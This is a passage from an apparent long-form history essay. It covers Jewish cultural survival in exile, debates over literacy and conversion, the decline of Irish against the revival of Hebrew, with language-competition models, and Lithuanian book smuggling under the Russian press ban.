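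Around the year 200, Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi compiled the Mishnah, a collection of legal rulings in six parts. It covers marriage, property, festivals and farming, and it describes the Temple's sacrifices in detail although nobody had performed them for 130 years. Scholars in Galilee and Babylonia (roughly modern Iraq) then argued over the Mishnah for three centuries. Their arguments fill two works: the Talmud of the Land of Israel, from the late fourth century, and the larger Babylonian Talmud, from the sixth. Both include rejected opinions, so a judge facing a new problem could see how earlier scholars had reasoned.

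The rabbis added a great deal of detail to the laws of the Torah, the five books of Moses. Hezser gives the example of the Sabbath. The Torah forbids work on that day but specifies little beyond lighting fires and gathering crops, so the rabbis discussed such questions as how to hand food to a beggar and which jewellery a woman could wear. A family that followed these rules was visibly Jewish every week, wherever it lived.

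Prayer took the place of sacrifice. The rabbis set the morning and afternoon prayers at the times of the old daily offerings and added a service on Sabbaths and festivals, when priests had made an extra offering at the Temple. Certain prayers and the public reading of the Torah required a quorum of ten adult men, none of whom had to be a priest or a rabbi, so ten men could start a congregation anywhere. A family living alone could not take full part. This gave Jews a reason to settle near one another, so their children grew up among other Jews.

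The calendar was harder to take abroad because it depended on a court in the Land of Israel. Jewish months follow the moon, so some years need a thirteenth month to keep the festivals in season. The court decided when to add one, and declared each new month after witnesses had seen the new moon. Messengers carried the news abroad, and distant communities kept an extra day of each festival in case they had the wrong date. A fixed calendar later replaced the witnesses with arithmetic. Nineteen solar years are almost exactly 235 lunar months, so seven years in every nineteen get an extra month. Tradition dates this calendar to the fourth century, but as late as 922 scholars in Palestine and Babylonia disagreed about the rules, and some communities celebrated Passover on different days. After the Babylonians won the argument, Jews in Spain and Persia could work out the same date without contacting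 each other.

Fathers also had a duty to teach their sons Torah. Rabbinic tradition credits a priest named Yehoshua ben Gamla with making this a rule for whole communities, as Facchini recounts in *The Return of the Grand Narrative*.

### What literacy may have cost

The economists Botticini and Eckstein, in *The Chosen Few*, argue that the duty to teach sons to read drove most of the surviving Jews out of Judaism. They estimate that the world's Jewish population fell from 5–5.5 million at the start of the first century to 1–1.2 million some six hundred years later, and they attribute only about half of the loss to massacres and general population decline. Slate's *The Myth of Jewish Literacy* (2012) puts their claim more starkly, saying that two million of the three million Jews who survived those losses stopped being Jewish over several generations.

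Most Jews at the time were farmers, and reading did not help them grow more food. *From Farmers to Merchants, Voluntary Conversions and Diaspora* (Botticini and Eckstein, 2006), an earlier version of the argument, puts a farm labourer's pay in Roman Palestine at 24 to 48 denarii a month and the price of a book at about 200, or four to eight months' pay. Food took 40–50% of a family's spending and taxes another 30%. While a boy was at school, his family also lost what he could have earned in the fields.

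In their model, a father who does not educate his son can stay in the community or convert. If he stays, he suffers a social penalty, p, because the rabbis and his neighbours look down on the unlearned. If he converts, he suffers a personal loss, πx, where x is his attachment to Judaism and π measures how much leaving hurts. He prefers to convert when πx is smaller than p. Without the penalty, a father with any attachment would keep his son at home and remain a Jew. Contempt for the ignorant therefore does as much to drive people out as school fees do. It also leads some reluctant fathers to pay for school, so the community becomes smaller and more learned. Here a people's own religious leaders made it harder to pass on their culture, whereas a hostile ruler did so in the models of cultural transmission described earlier.

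The 2006 paper has somewhat lower totals than the book, but it breaks them down by region.

| Region | Jews, about 65 | Jews, about 300 | Jews, about 550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestine | 2.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.2 million |
| Babylonia, Persia and Arabia | 1 million | 1–1.2 million | 0.8–1 million |
| Egypt and North Africa | 1 million | 0.1 million | Few |
| All regions | 4.5–5 million | 1.8–2 million | 1.2–1.5 million |
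| Jews as a share of the total population | 8.6% | 3.3% | 2.8% |

The total population of these regions fell by only about 13% between 65 and 550. Botticini and Eckstein find no evidence that Jews had fewer children, which leaves conversion, mainly to Christianity, as the remaining explanation. A net loss of 6 or 7% in each generation would be enough to produce the decline reported in the book, and few people would have noticed it within their own lifetimes.

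The first-century estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. Botticini and Eckstein acknowledge that other scholars have proposed anything from 2–3 million to 8 million. They also count between 1.25 and 1.3 million deaths in the two great revolts in Palestine and the one in Egypt. If there were only 2.5 million Jews before the revolts, those deaths would reduce the population to about 1.2 million, leaving no missing Jews to explain. The death tolls go back to ancient writers who may have exaggerated, so a lower starting figure would probably mean fewer deaths too. Even so, the figure of two million missing Jews depends heavily on which estimates one chooses.

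Historians have also objected that the rabbis had no power to make villagers send their sons to school. Hezser finds no organised school system in Roman Palestine at any time in antiquity. Early rabbinic texts rarely mention children's teachers, and only fairly well-off parents could spare a son from work. Ehrman, in *Could Jesus Read*, reports that Hezser and Meir Bar-Ilan put literacy in Roman Palestine at about 3%. If school was mostly for the better-off, few farmers can have left Judaism to escape the cost of schooling.

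The two sides are closer on the period after 200. Hezser agrees that teachers became easier to find and that more boys learned to read. Botticini and Eckstein point to Talmudic rulings on a communal tax for teachers' wages, and to more than 100 excavated synagogues in Palestine, most of them from the third to fifth centuries. But a synagogue did not need a literate congregation. According to Hezser, people could hear the Torah read aloud, listen to a rabbi's sermon or look at a biblical scene on a mosaic floor, and most learned their religion from their parents' customs. On that view, a religion based on a book could survive even if few of its followers could read.

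There is some evidence that Jews became Christians in large numbers. Christianity spread fastest where there were already large Jewish communities, and early Christian writers often described Jewish converts as poor and uneducated. *How many Jews became Christian* (Sim 2005) argues that the movement may never have included more than 1,000 Jews at any one time in the first century. This does not rule out later conversions, when the movement was larger. Sim estimates that there were about 7,500 Christians in total in the year 100, after growth of 40% a decade, and the same growth would give more than six million by 300.

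But converts had other reasons to leave. Christianity also dropped circumcision and many other requirements, and from the fourth century it had the support of Roman emperors. Facchini notes that Christianity spread first in the empire's great cities, which fits poorly with a theory about farmers. Facchini also notes that Botticini and Eckstein do not compare Jews with other minorities such as the Armenians. Many Jews probably left, but the evidence that they left because of schooling is weak.

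### A law without a capital

Reading became more useful after the Muslim conquests of the seventh century. Botticini and Eckstein write that between 750 and 900 nearly all the Jews of Mesopotamia and Persia left farming for crafts, trade and other work in towns. After that they rarely converted, and some migrated as far as Spain. Merchants in different cities could write to each other in Hebrew script and take disputes to courts that followed the same Talmud.

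The merchants also carried legal questions. A community that could not settle a problem wrote to the academies in Babylonia, where scholars discussed the letter at a public gathering. The written answers, or responsa, went back the same way. As the academies declined in the eleventh century, scholars in Spain, North Africa, France and Germany took over much of this work. Local customs diverged, but the scholars could still follow one another's reasoning. Joseph Karo, who lived in Ottoman Galilee, wrote a code of Jewish law that a press in Venice printed in 1565. Moses Isserles of Kraków added notes on Polish and German customs, and Jews across Europe and the Middle East used the combined text.

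Rulers could damage this network but not shut it down. In Paris in the 1240s, royal officials burned cartloads of Talmud manuscripts after a public trial of the book. French Jewish scholarship suffered badly, but the king of France had no power over copies in Spain or Egypt. (Digital archives, which a later section covers, may give a ruler more reach.)

Jews governed much of their own local life because rulers found it convenient. A king would rather collect one sum from a community than pursue each household. The community's leaders divided the tax among households, and in return the king let them run courts for disputes between Jews. The leaders also paid for schools, poor relief and burials. They could excommunicate anyone who defied the court, and other Jews would then not trade, eat or pray with him. This threat was serious because in most places a Jew could leave the community only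 by converting.

The largest such system was in Poland-Lithuania. From about 1580 a Council of Four Lands represented the Jews of Greater Poland, Lesser Poland, Ruthenia and Volhynia. It usually met at the fairs of Lublin and Jarosław, where merchants and rabbis already gathered. Its members divided the national Jewish tax among communities, heard disputes between them and paid agents to lobby the king and parliament. Lithuania's Jews had their own council from 1623. Wealthy families dominated both councils, which ran up large debts. In 1764 parliament abolished them and decided to tax Jews individually. The state had supported this form of Jewish self-government while it brought in money, and could end it with one law. By then Poland-Lithuania had perhaps 750,000 Jews, more than any other country, and their local communities and courts carried on.

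The Talmud attributes to Samuel, a third-century Babylonian rabbi, the principle that "the law of the land is law". It made a king's taxes and property rules binding under Jewish law, so Jews could live under foreign rulers without treating every tax as a religious problem. It did not let the king permit what the Torah forbade, such as work on the Sabbath. Medieval rabbis added that a king's law had to apply equally to all his subjects, and that seizing one man's property was robbery. A Jew in Kraków or Baghdad could therefore pay his taxes loyally without accepting that the ruler had any say over his marriage or his prayers. The same principle ruled out most rebellions. For many centuries after the failed revolts, few Jews tried to win back their country by force.

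### Praying for Jerusalem

Jews nevertheless asked God three times a day to give them back the country. In the central daily prayer, which they say facing Jerusalem, they ask God to gather the exiles, restore the judges and rebuild the city. In autumn, Jews in both Poland and Yemen began to mention rain in their prayers because the rainy season was starting in the Land of Israel.

Two annual observances helped Jews in the diaspora preserve the memory of Jerusalem. On the Ninth of Av, in summer, Jews fast, sit on the floor and read the Book of Lamentations in memory of the Temple. They added laments for later disasters, including the massacres of Jews in the Rhineland in 1096, linking these losses to the loss of the Temple. At Passover, in spring, families retell the biblical escape from slavery in Egypt and end the meal with "Next year in Jerusalem".

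The Passover meal also spared parents from deciding whether and when to tell a child about the past, a decision that silenced many families of the Katyn victims. At Passover, the youngest child asks why this night is different from other nights, and the adults have to answer. They read the answer from a book, so even a father who knows little history can give it. On Assmann's distinction, family talk about the Temple would have died out by about 150, but ritual and text kept the memory in use.

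It is harder to know whether people meant their prayers for return literally. In 1665–66 Sabbatai Zevi, a man from Smyrna, claimed to be the messiah, and many Jews from Yemen to Amsterdam believed him. Some sold their property and prepared to leave for the Land of Israel. This response suggests that many people did mean their prayers literally. The Ottoman authorities then made Zevi choose between death and Islam, and he converted. The episode made rabbis more suspicious of anyone who promised to hurry the return.

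### Forced conversion in Spain and Portugal

In 1391 mobs attacked Jewish quarters across Spain, and tens of thousands of Jews accepted baptism to save their lives. In 1492 the crown ordered the remaining Jews to convert or leave. Many crossed into Portugal, where King Manuel had most of them baptised by force in 1497. Church law counted the converts as Christians, so the Inquisition could try them for heresy if they kept Jewish customs. It relied on servants and neighbours to report small signs, such as clean linen on a Friday evening or a chimney without smoke on a cold Saturday.

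Secret Jews lost almost everything the rabbis had built, because they could not own Hebrew books, gather ten men for prayer or write to a rabbi. They could practise only at home, and over a few generations most families became ordinary Catholics. Some families in the Portuguese town of Belmonte kept practising in secret. When Samuel Schwarz, a Jewish mining engineer from Poland, came across them in 1917, women were passing on prayers in Portuguese by heart. They had nearly forgotten Hebrew and doubted that Schwarz was Jewish until he recited a prayer containing *Adonai*, a Hebrew name for God that they still used. After 420 years, these families still had a Jewish identity but had kept little of the law or the language.

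Some descendants of Jews who had converted to Christianity escaped to Amsterdam around 1600 and became practising Jews. They relied on rabbis from other cities to teach them Jewish practice and on prayer books in Spanish. Families that had kept only their Jewish identity could recover the rest of the tradition because other Jewish communities had preserved it.

### Losses after emancipation

Tolerance was in some ways harder to resist than the Inquisition. France made its Jews citizens in 1791, and other European states followed over the next century. During the debate over citizenship, the deputy Clermont-Tonnerre argued that France should refuse Jews everything as a nation and grant them everything as individuals. Communal courts lost their power over civil disputes, and excommunication meant little to someone who could live and work among non-Jews. The old principle that "the law of the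 land is law" had helped Jews stay apart, but in 1807 an assembly of rabbis and laymen called by Napoleon used it to declare French civil law binding on Jews, which helped them fit in.

Many careers in the German states still required baptism. The poet Heinrich Heine, who converted in 1825, called baptism his ticket of admission to European culture. The philosopher Moses Mendelssohn had six children who reached adulthood, and four of them became Christians. The German states largely met Fouka's conditions for successful assimilation, which are that a minority can attain the majority's identity and gains by doing so.

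Most Jews who assimilated never formally converted. They followed fewer religious rules in each generation and married people who followed none. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of American Jews who had married since 2010 had a non-Jewish spouse, compared with 18% of those who married before 1980. Among Orthodox Jews, who still live largely by rabbinic law, the figure was about 2%. Part of the gap exists because people who marry non-Jews often stop being Orthodox. But families that followed the rules also kept the neighbourhoods, schools and prayer quorums that came with them.

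### From prayer to politics

Some Jews wanted to take part in European life without giving up their religion, but prayers for a return to Jerusalem were an obstacle. From 1819, Reform congregations in Germany altered or removed some of these prayers. In 1885, American Reform rabbis declared that Jews were "no longer a nation, but a religious community" and did not expect to return to Palestine.

The Zionists drew the opposite conclusion from the events of the same century. Pogroms in Russia and antisemitism in the West convinced them that Europe would never fully accept Jews, and they stopped waiting for God to bring about the return. Theodor Herzl, a secular journalist from Vienna, called the first Zionist Congress for 1897 in Munich, but had to move it to Basel because local Jewish leaders objected. The Congress's programme demanded a home in Palestine "secured by public law".

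Six years later Britain offered the movement land in East Africa, and Herzl presented it to the congress as a temporary refuge shortly after a deadly pogrom in Kishinev. Delegates voted 295 to 178 to investigate, but many of the Russian delegates, whose communities were in the most danger, walked out. The congress rejected the offer in 1905. Many of the men who opposed it no longer prayed regularly, but they had grown up with the prayers and would not accept another country in place of Palestine.

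Many Orthodox rabbis regarded a secular movement to end the exile as a sin. They cited a passage in the Talmud in which God makes the Jews swear not to return by force or rebel against the nations. The Bund, a Jewish socialist party founded in Vilnius in 1897, wanted Jews to fight for equality and Yiddish-language cultural autonomy where they lived. In the Warsaw city election of December 1938, it won 17 of the 20 seats that went to Jewish parties.

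The liturgy alone cannot explain why the Zionists prevailed. Between 1881 and 1914 about two million Jews left eastern Europe, most of them for the United States, while only tens of thousands went to Palestine. The United States restricted immigration in the 1920s, and the Nazis then murdered most of the people who had voted for the Bund or followed the anti-Zionist rabbis. But the prayers had settled which land a Jewish national movement would claim. They had also preserved Hebrew, though not as a language for conversation, and the delegates at Basel debated mostly in German.

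## Losing and reviving a language: Irish and Hebrew

When the Zionist delegates met in Basel in 1897, more than 600,000 people in Ireland could speak Irish, while only a handful of families anywhere used Hebrew at home. Today millions of Israelis speak Hebrew every day. In the Republic of Ireland, which has promoted Irish since independence, about 72,000 people speak it daily outside school.

### When parents stopped passing on Irish

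The census first asked about Irish in 1851, just after the Great Famine.

| Census, all Ireland | Could speak Irish | Share of population | Spoke only Irish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 1,524,000 | 23% | 320,000 |
| 1861 | 1,106,000 | 19% | 163,000 |
| 1871 | 818,000 | 15% | 104,000 |
| 1881 | 950,000 | 18% | 64,000 |
| 1891 | 680,000 | 14% | 38,000 |
| 1901 | 641,000 | 14% | 21,000 |
| 1911 | 582,000 | 13% | 17,000 |

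The apparent recovery of Irish in the 1881 census came from a better form. *The Decline of the Irish Language in North Tipperary* (Ò Gliasdin, 2021) reports that the question about Irish had until then been a footnote to the one on literacy. Many speakers also hid their Irish. A newspaper article on the 1891 census, *Irish-Speaking Persons in Ireland*, complained that people who knew only "yes" and "no" in English had put themselves down as English speakers. The real number of Irish speakers was probably higher than the recorded total throughout.

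The number of people who spoke only Irish fell by 95% in sixty years. Parents who spoke only Irish had to raise their children in it, whereas bilingual parents could choose English.

Historians can use ages in the census to work out when parents made that choice. Someone who was 60 in 1881 and spoke Irish had probably learned it as a child in the 1820s. In a 1984 study, Garret FitzGerald, then Ireland's prime minister, used this method to estimate the minimum share of each generation that grew up with Irish. His figures are about 45% for children born in the 1770s, 41% for the first decade of the nineteenth century, 28% for the 1830s and 13% for the 1860s. Irish declined much earlier in some districts. In Upper Ormond in north Tipperary, 21% of people born in the 1770s spoke Irish, but by 1851 only 2.3% of the population did.

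Parents were therefore giving up Irish well before the Famine. Rapid population growth hid this, because the number of speakers could rise while their share of the population fell. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda estimates that there were 3 to 3.5 million speakers just before the Famine, an all-time high.

### The Famine and emigration

In *The Great Famine in Ireland*, Falc'her-Poyroux (2014) writes that about one million people died between 1845 and 1850 and another 1.5 million left. He subtracts the number of Irish speakers in the 1851 census from estimates for the 1840s and concludes that at least 1.5 million Irish speakers died or emigrated. But he also argues that Irish-speaking areas did not lose a larger share of their population than other areas. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if Irish speakers had died and emigrated at the same rate as everyone else, they would have made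 up about one million of the 2.5 million.

Undercounting in 1851 probably explains part of the gap. The rest may reflect heavier losses among Irish speakers than county totals show, since the poorest families in a county were more likely to speak Irish. Buttimer writes in *Language and Literacy* that mortality was greatest where Irish was still the main language. Falc'her-Poyroux's comparison of counties is also weaker than it looks, because he counts Waterford as English-speaking when much of the county spoke Irish.

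Emigration also affected children still in Ireland, because their parents expected many of them to leave. One emigrant father wrote home, in Irish, begging his family for God's sake to teach the children English. A mother in Mayo could love Irish and still decide that her daughter would need English in Boston or Liverpool. In the model where parents choose how hard to teach their own language, the value they place on passing it on (V) was falling.

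### Schools, courts and work

Irish parents paid for English lessons before the state offered any. In the 1820s, between 300,000 and 400,000 children attended hedge schools, where teachers lived on fees from parents and taught in barns or cabins, or occasionally outdoors. Many of these schools taught reading in English, and there were few printed books in Irish.

*Mind Your Language*, by Fernihough, Colvin and McLaughlin, uses individual records from the 1901 census to examine how the schooling of a community's older members affected the language of younger ones. The older people had learned to read in private, voluntary schools before the state made schooling compulsory, and their education still influenced which language later generations used. Fernihough and colleagues conclude that demand for English, rather than a policy imposed from above, drove the shift from Irish to English.

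The National Schools, which the government began to fund in 1831, taught in English and ignored Irish. One of their textbooks told pupils that everyone in the British Isles spoke the same language, "all at least who are educated". No official rule banned Irish, but many teachers hung a tally stick around a child's neck and cut a notch in it each time the child spoke Irish. Parents often supported the practice. Welsh schools used a similar token, and Welsh survived much better, so the punishment alone cannot explain the decline of Irish.

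A five-year-old who already speaks Irish will not usually lose it by learning English at school. So the falling share of children who could speak any Irish means that parents had stopped speaking it to them. Schools made this easier by teaching pupils enough English to later raise their own children in it.

English was also the language of government, and a law of 1737 required it in court proceedings. During the land disputes around 1880, some tenants in south Tipperary still spoke no English, and a priest offered to interpret for them in the land courts. People increasingly did business in English at shops, fairs and large farms. The Catholic Church trained most of its priests in English at Maynooth.

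The historian Gearóid Ó Tuathaigh attributes the shift to English to conquest and the exercise of power, not simply to the Irish choosing the more convenient language, according to *I mBéal an Bháis*, Ó Drisceoil's (2016) review of his book. This view is compatible with the census findings. Parents did choose English, but conquest had given the land, the courts and the best jobs to people who spoke it. A ruler who controls which language brings such advantages can leave much of the assimilation to parents.

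### A model of competing languages

Each family that changed to English also gave its neighbours one less reason to keep Irish. In 2003 the mathematicians Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz expressed this process in an equation. Suppose everybody speaks one of two languages, x is the share who speak the first, and s is its status, meaning the advantages of speaking it. Status runs from 0 to 1, and the other language has status 1 − s. Then:

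dx/dt = (1 − x)x^a s − x(1 − x)^a(1 − s)

The first term represents people who take up the language, and the second represents people who leave it. Both depend on how many people already speak the language being adopted. When the exponent a is above 1, doubling a language's share of speakers more than doubles the rate at which each non-speaker switches to it.

If 40% of the population speaks a language with a status of 0.4, and a is 1.31, the inflow is about 0.07 and the outflow about 0.12, so x falls at a rate of about 0.05 per unit of time. The rate is still about 0.05 when x has dropped to 0.2, but only half as many speakers remain, so the language is losing speakers at a rate of 25% per unit of time, up from 13% at the start.

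A language with a status of 0.4 needs about 79% of the population to hold its position. If its share is smaller, it dies out, and if its share is larger, the other language does. Recovery also becomes harder as a language shrinks. A language spoken by 40% of the population would begin to grow if its status rose above about 0.53, but one spoken by 13%, the share that spoke Irish in 1911, would need a status above about 0.64.

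Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records of 42 declining languages, including Welsh and Scottish Gaelic in competition with English, and found that *a* was usually close to 1.31. Stauffer and Schulze's *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages* gives fitted status values ranging from 0.26 to 0.46 for Welsh, Gaelic and Quechua, a language of the Andes.

The fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers infer status from the decline it is supposed to explain. Status also covers everything from jobs to shame, and the equation holds it constant, so it cannot represent the effect of a famine or a new government.

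The equation also leaves out bilinguals, although they are central to most language shifts. In Wales, the share of people who spoke only Welsh fell from 30% in 1891 to 6% in 1921, while the share who spoke both Welsh and English rose from 24% to 31%, according to A Vision of Ireland's *1921 Census of England and Wales*.

In *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete* (2010), Mira, Seoane and Nieto added a bilingual group to a model of two competing languages. When someone who speaks only one language leaves the population, k is the chance that their replacement is bilingual rather than a speaker of only the other language. They interpret k as the similarity of the languages. Both languages can survive if k is above about 0.35, though k must be much higher if their status is very unequal. Irish and English are not similar, so few families would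 remain bilingual without a deliberate effort.

This model's predictions are fragile. Mira and colleagues estimated a status of 0.26 for Galician, which is closely related to Spanish, and predicted that it would eventually die out, though not within this century or the next. Seoane and Mira (2017), in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages*, fitted the same model to 2008 survey data, found a status of 0.46 and predicted that both languages could survive.

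Blythe (2015), in *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics*, is more pessimistic about bilingualism. He concludes that even in models with bilinguals, the dominant language usually displaces the weaker one unless the weaker one has its own territory or someone intervenes, for example by adding it to the school curriculum. Ireland eventually tried both territory and intervention.

### Nationalism in English

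Irish nationalism became a mass movement during the decades when the language was declining fastest. Religion already set Catholics apart from their rulers, and tenants had a grievance against their landlords whatever language they spoke. English also helped the movement grow, because a newspaper printed in Dublin could reach readers in Cork, and speeches could put pressure on British politicians and raise money in America. Thomas Davis, who co-founded the nationalist newspaper *The Nation* in 1842, argued in English that a people without its own language was only half a nation.

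The Poles relied more on their language than the Irish did because Polish had never lost its educated speakers. Nobles, professors and novelists used it throughout the partitions. The Gaelic lords who had employed Irish-language poets and lawyers lost their power in the seventeenth century, after which Irish increasingly became the language of the rural poor. An Irish nationalist in 1840 had few newspapers, courts or colleges in which to use it.

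Douglas Hyde, a Protestant clergyman's son, tried to revive the Irish language. In an 1892 lecture on "de-anglicising" Ireland, he attacked his compatriots for imitating the English while claiming to hate them. The following year he helped found the Gaelic League, which ran Irish classes, dances and festivals across the country. The League persuaded the new National University to require Irish for admission from 1913. Hyde wanted the League to stay out of politics and resigned as president in 1915, when members committed it to Irish independence. Most of the men who signed the 1916 proclamation had been League members.

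The revival worked better among learners than among native speakers. DBnomics' *Percentage of Irish Speakers of all Ages* covers the 26 counties that became the Free State. Between 1891 and 1926, the number of Irish speakers in Leinster, the province around Dublin, rose from 14,000 to 101,000. In Munster it fell from 308,000 to 198,000, and in Connacht from 275,000 to 175,000. The share of Irish speakers across the 26 counties slipped only from 19% to 18%, but people who had studied Irish in class were replacing people who had grown up with it. By then nationalism had also made it respectable to claim some Irish. *A sociolinguistic analysis of a national language* argues that observers underestimated the number of speakers in the nineteenth century and grossly exaggerated it in the twentieth.

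### Irish after a century of independence

The new state made Irish its national language, required it in schools and gave Irish speakers an advantage in getting public jobs. It also gave special support to the Gaeltacht, the mostly western districts where Irish was still the everyday language.

In the 2022 census, 1,873,997 people, or 40% of those aged three and over, said they could speak Irish, according to the CSO's *Irish Language and the Gaeltacht*. Only 71,968 of them spoke it daily outside education, while 553,965 used it only within education and almost 473,000 never spoke it. More than half said they did not speak it well. Two thirds of people aged 6 to 19 said they could speak Irish, but only 30% of those in their early thirties did. Schools teach some Irish to nearly every child, but most pupils stop using it soon after leaving.

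Irish has also declined in the Gaeltacht. About 66% of people there could speak it in 2022, down from 69% in 2011, and only 20,261 spoke it daily. Most daily speakers now live outside the Gaeltacht, and many are committed learners or parents who send their children to Irish-medium schools.

Fewer people claim to know Welsh than Irish, but more use it. The Journal reports that about 20% of people in Wales say they can speak Welsh, and around 10% of adults over 25 say they speak it every day. The daily-use figure comes from face-to-face interviews and is probably too high, but the comparable share for Irish is below 2%.

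### How Hebrew became a mother tongue

Hebrew had been a language of prayer and scholarship for many centuries, and Jews from different countries sometimes spoke it to one another when they shared no other language. By the 1880s it also had novels and newspapers, but hardly any child learned to speak it at home.

Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a journalist from the Russian Empire, moved to Jerusalem in 1881 and insisted that his household speak only Hebrew. His son, born in 1882, is usually described as the first native speaker of modern Hebrew. Ben-Yehuda also coined words for modern objects and compiled a large dictionary. But one family could not provide a child with Hebrew-speaking playmates, and few others followed his example at first.

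Schools and settlements did more to spread spoken Hebrew. From the late 1880s, teachers in the new Jewish farming villages began teaching ordinary subjects in Hebrew, and a Hebrew kindergarten opened in Rishon LeZion in 1898. Many of the teachers were still learning to speak the language themselves. Their pupils used it with one another and later with their own children. After 1904 a wave of young Zionist immigrants adopted Hebrew on principle, and Tel Aviv, founded in 1909, used it in its schools and offices.

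In 1913 a German Jewish charity planned to teach science in German at a technical college in Haifa. Teachers and pupils went on strike across Palestine, and the college's board gave way. A count by Zionist organisations in 1916–18 found that about 40% of Jews in Palestine used Hebrew as their main language, with much higher shares among children in Tel Aviv and the farming villages. By 1922, when Britain made Hebrew an official language alongside English and Arabic, it was the only mother tongue many young people had ever had.

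The competition equation, like the earlier model of cultural transmission, does not account for people who know a language from books. Thousands of adults already knew Hebrew this way and agreed to speak it to children.

### What Ireland lacked

By 1922 almost everyone in Ireland spoke English, so neighbours did not need Irish to understand each other. Jews arriving in Palestine might speak Yiddish, Arabic, Russian or Judaeo-Spanish, and Hebrew was the one language most educated men among them had studied. The need for a common language does not fully explain Hebrew's success, because most European immigrants could have managed in Yiddish. Hebrew also succeeded partly at the expense of other Jewish languages. Zionists campaigned hard against Yiddish, and in the 1920s militant students broke up Yiddish events in Tel Aviv.

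Irish also had few readers. The geographer Ernst Georg Ravenstein estimated in 1879 that probably fewer than 5,000 people could read a book in Irish. Jewish boys in eastern Europe normally learned to read Hebrew from early childhood, so Hebrew teachers and newspaper editors could recruit from many people who already read the language.

The two movements also differed in who joined and who left. Jews who cared little about Hebrew could go to New York, and most emigrants from eastern Europe did. Those who chose Palestine were unusually committed and often settled together in places where children could hear Hebrew in class, at play and at work. Irish enthusiasts mostly lived among English speakers, while young people from the Gaeltacht left for Dublin, Britain or America. The Free State asked teachers to restore Irish, but most pupils had no one to speak it with after class. Both cases fit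 Bisin and Verdier's "It takes a village" example, in which home teaching alone is not enough.

A few families in Belfast later tried something closer to the Hebrew method. From 1969 they built houses next to one another on Shaw's Road, raised their children in Irish and opened an Irish-medium school, which the authorities at first refused to fund. Other Irish-medium schools followed. The project depended on parents willing to organise their lives around a language, but it did not need a state or a large population.

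### What a nation loses with its language

The Irish remained a nation after switching to English, but the writer Seán de Fréine argued that losing their language damaged their confidence and self-awareness. His claim is hard to test because the generation that switched also went through famine and mass emigration, and its grandchildren were confident enough to found a state.

Most Irish people can no longer read their country's older poetry, laws and histories without a translator. Between 1824 and 1846, army surveyors mapped Ireland and wrote its place names in English spelling. Kildare comes from *Cill Dara*, "church of the oak", but the name has no meaning to someone who speaks only English. Songs and stories that no one had written down could disappear when the last person who knew them died. Collectors saved many in the 1930s, some from speakers whose own Irish was changing as their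 neighbours stopped using it. Seán Ó hAodha, a fisherman from County Cork, for example, no longer always changed the beginnings of words where Irish grammar requires it.

The change also left Irish readers with newspapers, schoolbooks and novels produced largely in Britain. Irish writers responded with newspapers and a literature of their own in English, and gained readers around the world. But they had to compete with British publishers for Irish readers, whereas Polish novelists under the tsar faced little such competition from Russians, because few Russian writers could write in Polish.

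More than a century of self-government has not made Irish the everyday language again, because language laws cannot make parents speak it at home.

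## Banned books and underground publishing

Irish had few printed books, and few people who could read them, while it was losing its speakers. Lithuanian peasants were better prepared when Russia banned their books in the 1860s. Many took a Lithuanian prayer book to church, and in some parishes up to 60% of adults could read (Merkys 2005, *Lietuvių draudžiamosios spaudos ir tautinės tapatybės sąsajos*, "Links between the banned Lithuanian press and national identity"). They were willing to buy books from abroad, and some of their neighbours were willing to carry them over the border.

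### Smuggled books in Lithuania, 1864–1904

After the rising of 1863–64, Russian officials wanted to separate Lithuanian peasants from Polish nobles and the Catholic Church. In 1864 the governor-general in Vilnius ordered that Lithuanian textbooks use Cyrillic, the Russian alphabet. The next year his successor, Konstantin Kaufman, banned all Lithuanian publications in Latin letters, including imports. The historian Aleksei Miller argues that the government wanted to protect Lithuanians from becoming Poles. Merkys replies that the interior minister's 1865 circular also listed spreading Russian as a purpose.

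The state printed its own Lithuanian books in Cyrillic, but it produced only 55 titles in forty years. Vilnius publishers had published 171 Lithuanian books between 1854 and 1865, as Stražas reports in *Lithuania 1863-1893* (1996). Peasants associated Cyrillic with the Orthodox Church and refused the state's books even when officials gave them away.

Motiejus Valančius, a Catholic bishop in western Lithuania, organised the first large book-smuggling network. He sent money to Prussia for a printing press and from 1867 had priests distribute the books, according to Atlas Obscura's *The 19th-Century Lithuanians Who Smuggled Books to Save Their Language*. Stražas credits him with 19,000 religious books. His pamphlets told readers to boycott state schools, teach their children at home and hide their books from the gendarmes. In 1870 the Russian authorities broke up the network with Prussian help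 and exiled five priests and two smugglers.

Several printers in East Prussia, which had a Lithuanian minority, welcomed the business. They produced 2,687 Lithuanian titles during the ban, about 2,000 of them for readers under Russian rule. Lithuanian emigrants in the United States published another 712 books. Print runs could be small. *Aušra* ("The Dawn"), the first national newspaper, had a print run of 1,000 copies, according to *„Aušros“ knygnešiai* ("The book carriers of *Aušra*"; Merkys, 1995).

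Some smuggled books looked legal. Kaufman's officials had confiscated more than 100,000 books from printers and booksellers, but in 1870 the government returned them and let their owners sell the religious ones. Printers in Prussia then printed new prayer books with "Vilnius" and a date from before the ban, so a policeman could not easily tell them from old stock.

### A smuggling business

From about 1883 to 1895, two peasants, Jurgis Bielinis and Kazys Ūdra, ran a smuggling society from the village of Garšviai, near Panevėžys. Each member contributed 200 roubles. They often walked to East Prussia, which took about two weeks. On each trip they could bring back about 15 bags of publications, worth about 400 roubles. They hired carts to take the bags to the border, local peasants to carry them across, and more carts to take them to hiding places inland. Stražas describes how Jewish merchants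 elsewhere helped hide and distribute the books at considerable risk.

Smugglers preferred dark, wet nights. In winter they avoided fresh snow because it would show their tracks, but a blizzard covered tracks as they walked. Women dressed as beggars and hid books in sacks of bread, cheese or eggs, according to Atlas Obscura.

The Garšviai society marked up its books by about 50%, but many customers bought on credit and policemen wanted bribes, and Ūdra ended up in debt. Invoices from one of the society's printers list 12,025 copies. About a third were fiction, mostly collections of songs; 18% dealt with history, culture and language; and 15% were primers and textbooks. The society also bought 765 copies of a guide to interpreting dreams. This printer produced few religious books, so his invoices understate the demand for prayer books, which sold well and allowed a higher mark-up.

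### Seizures and punishments

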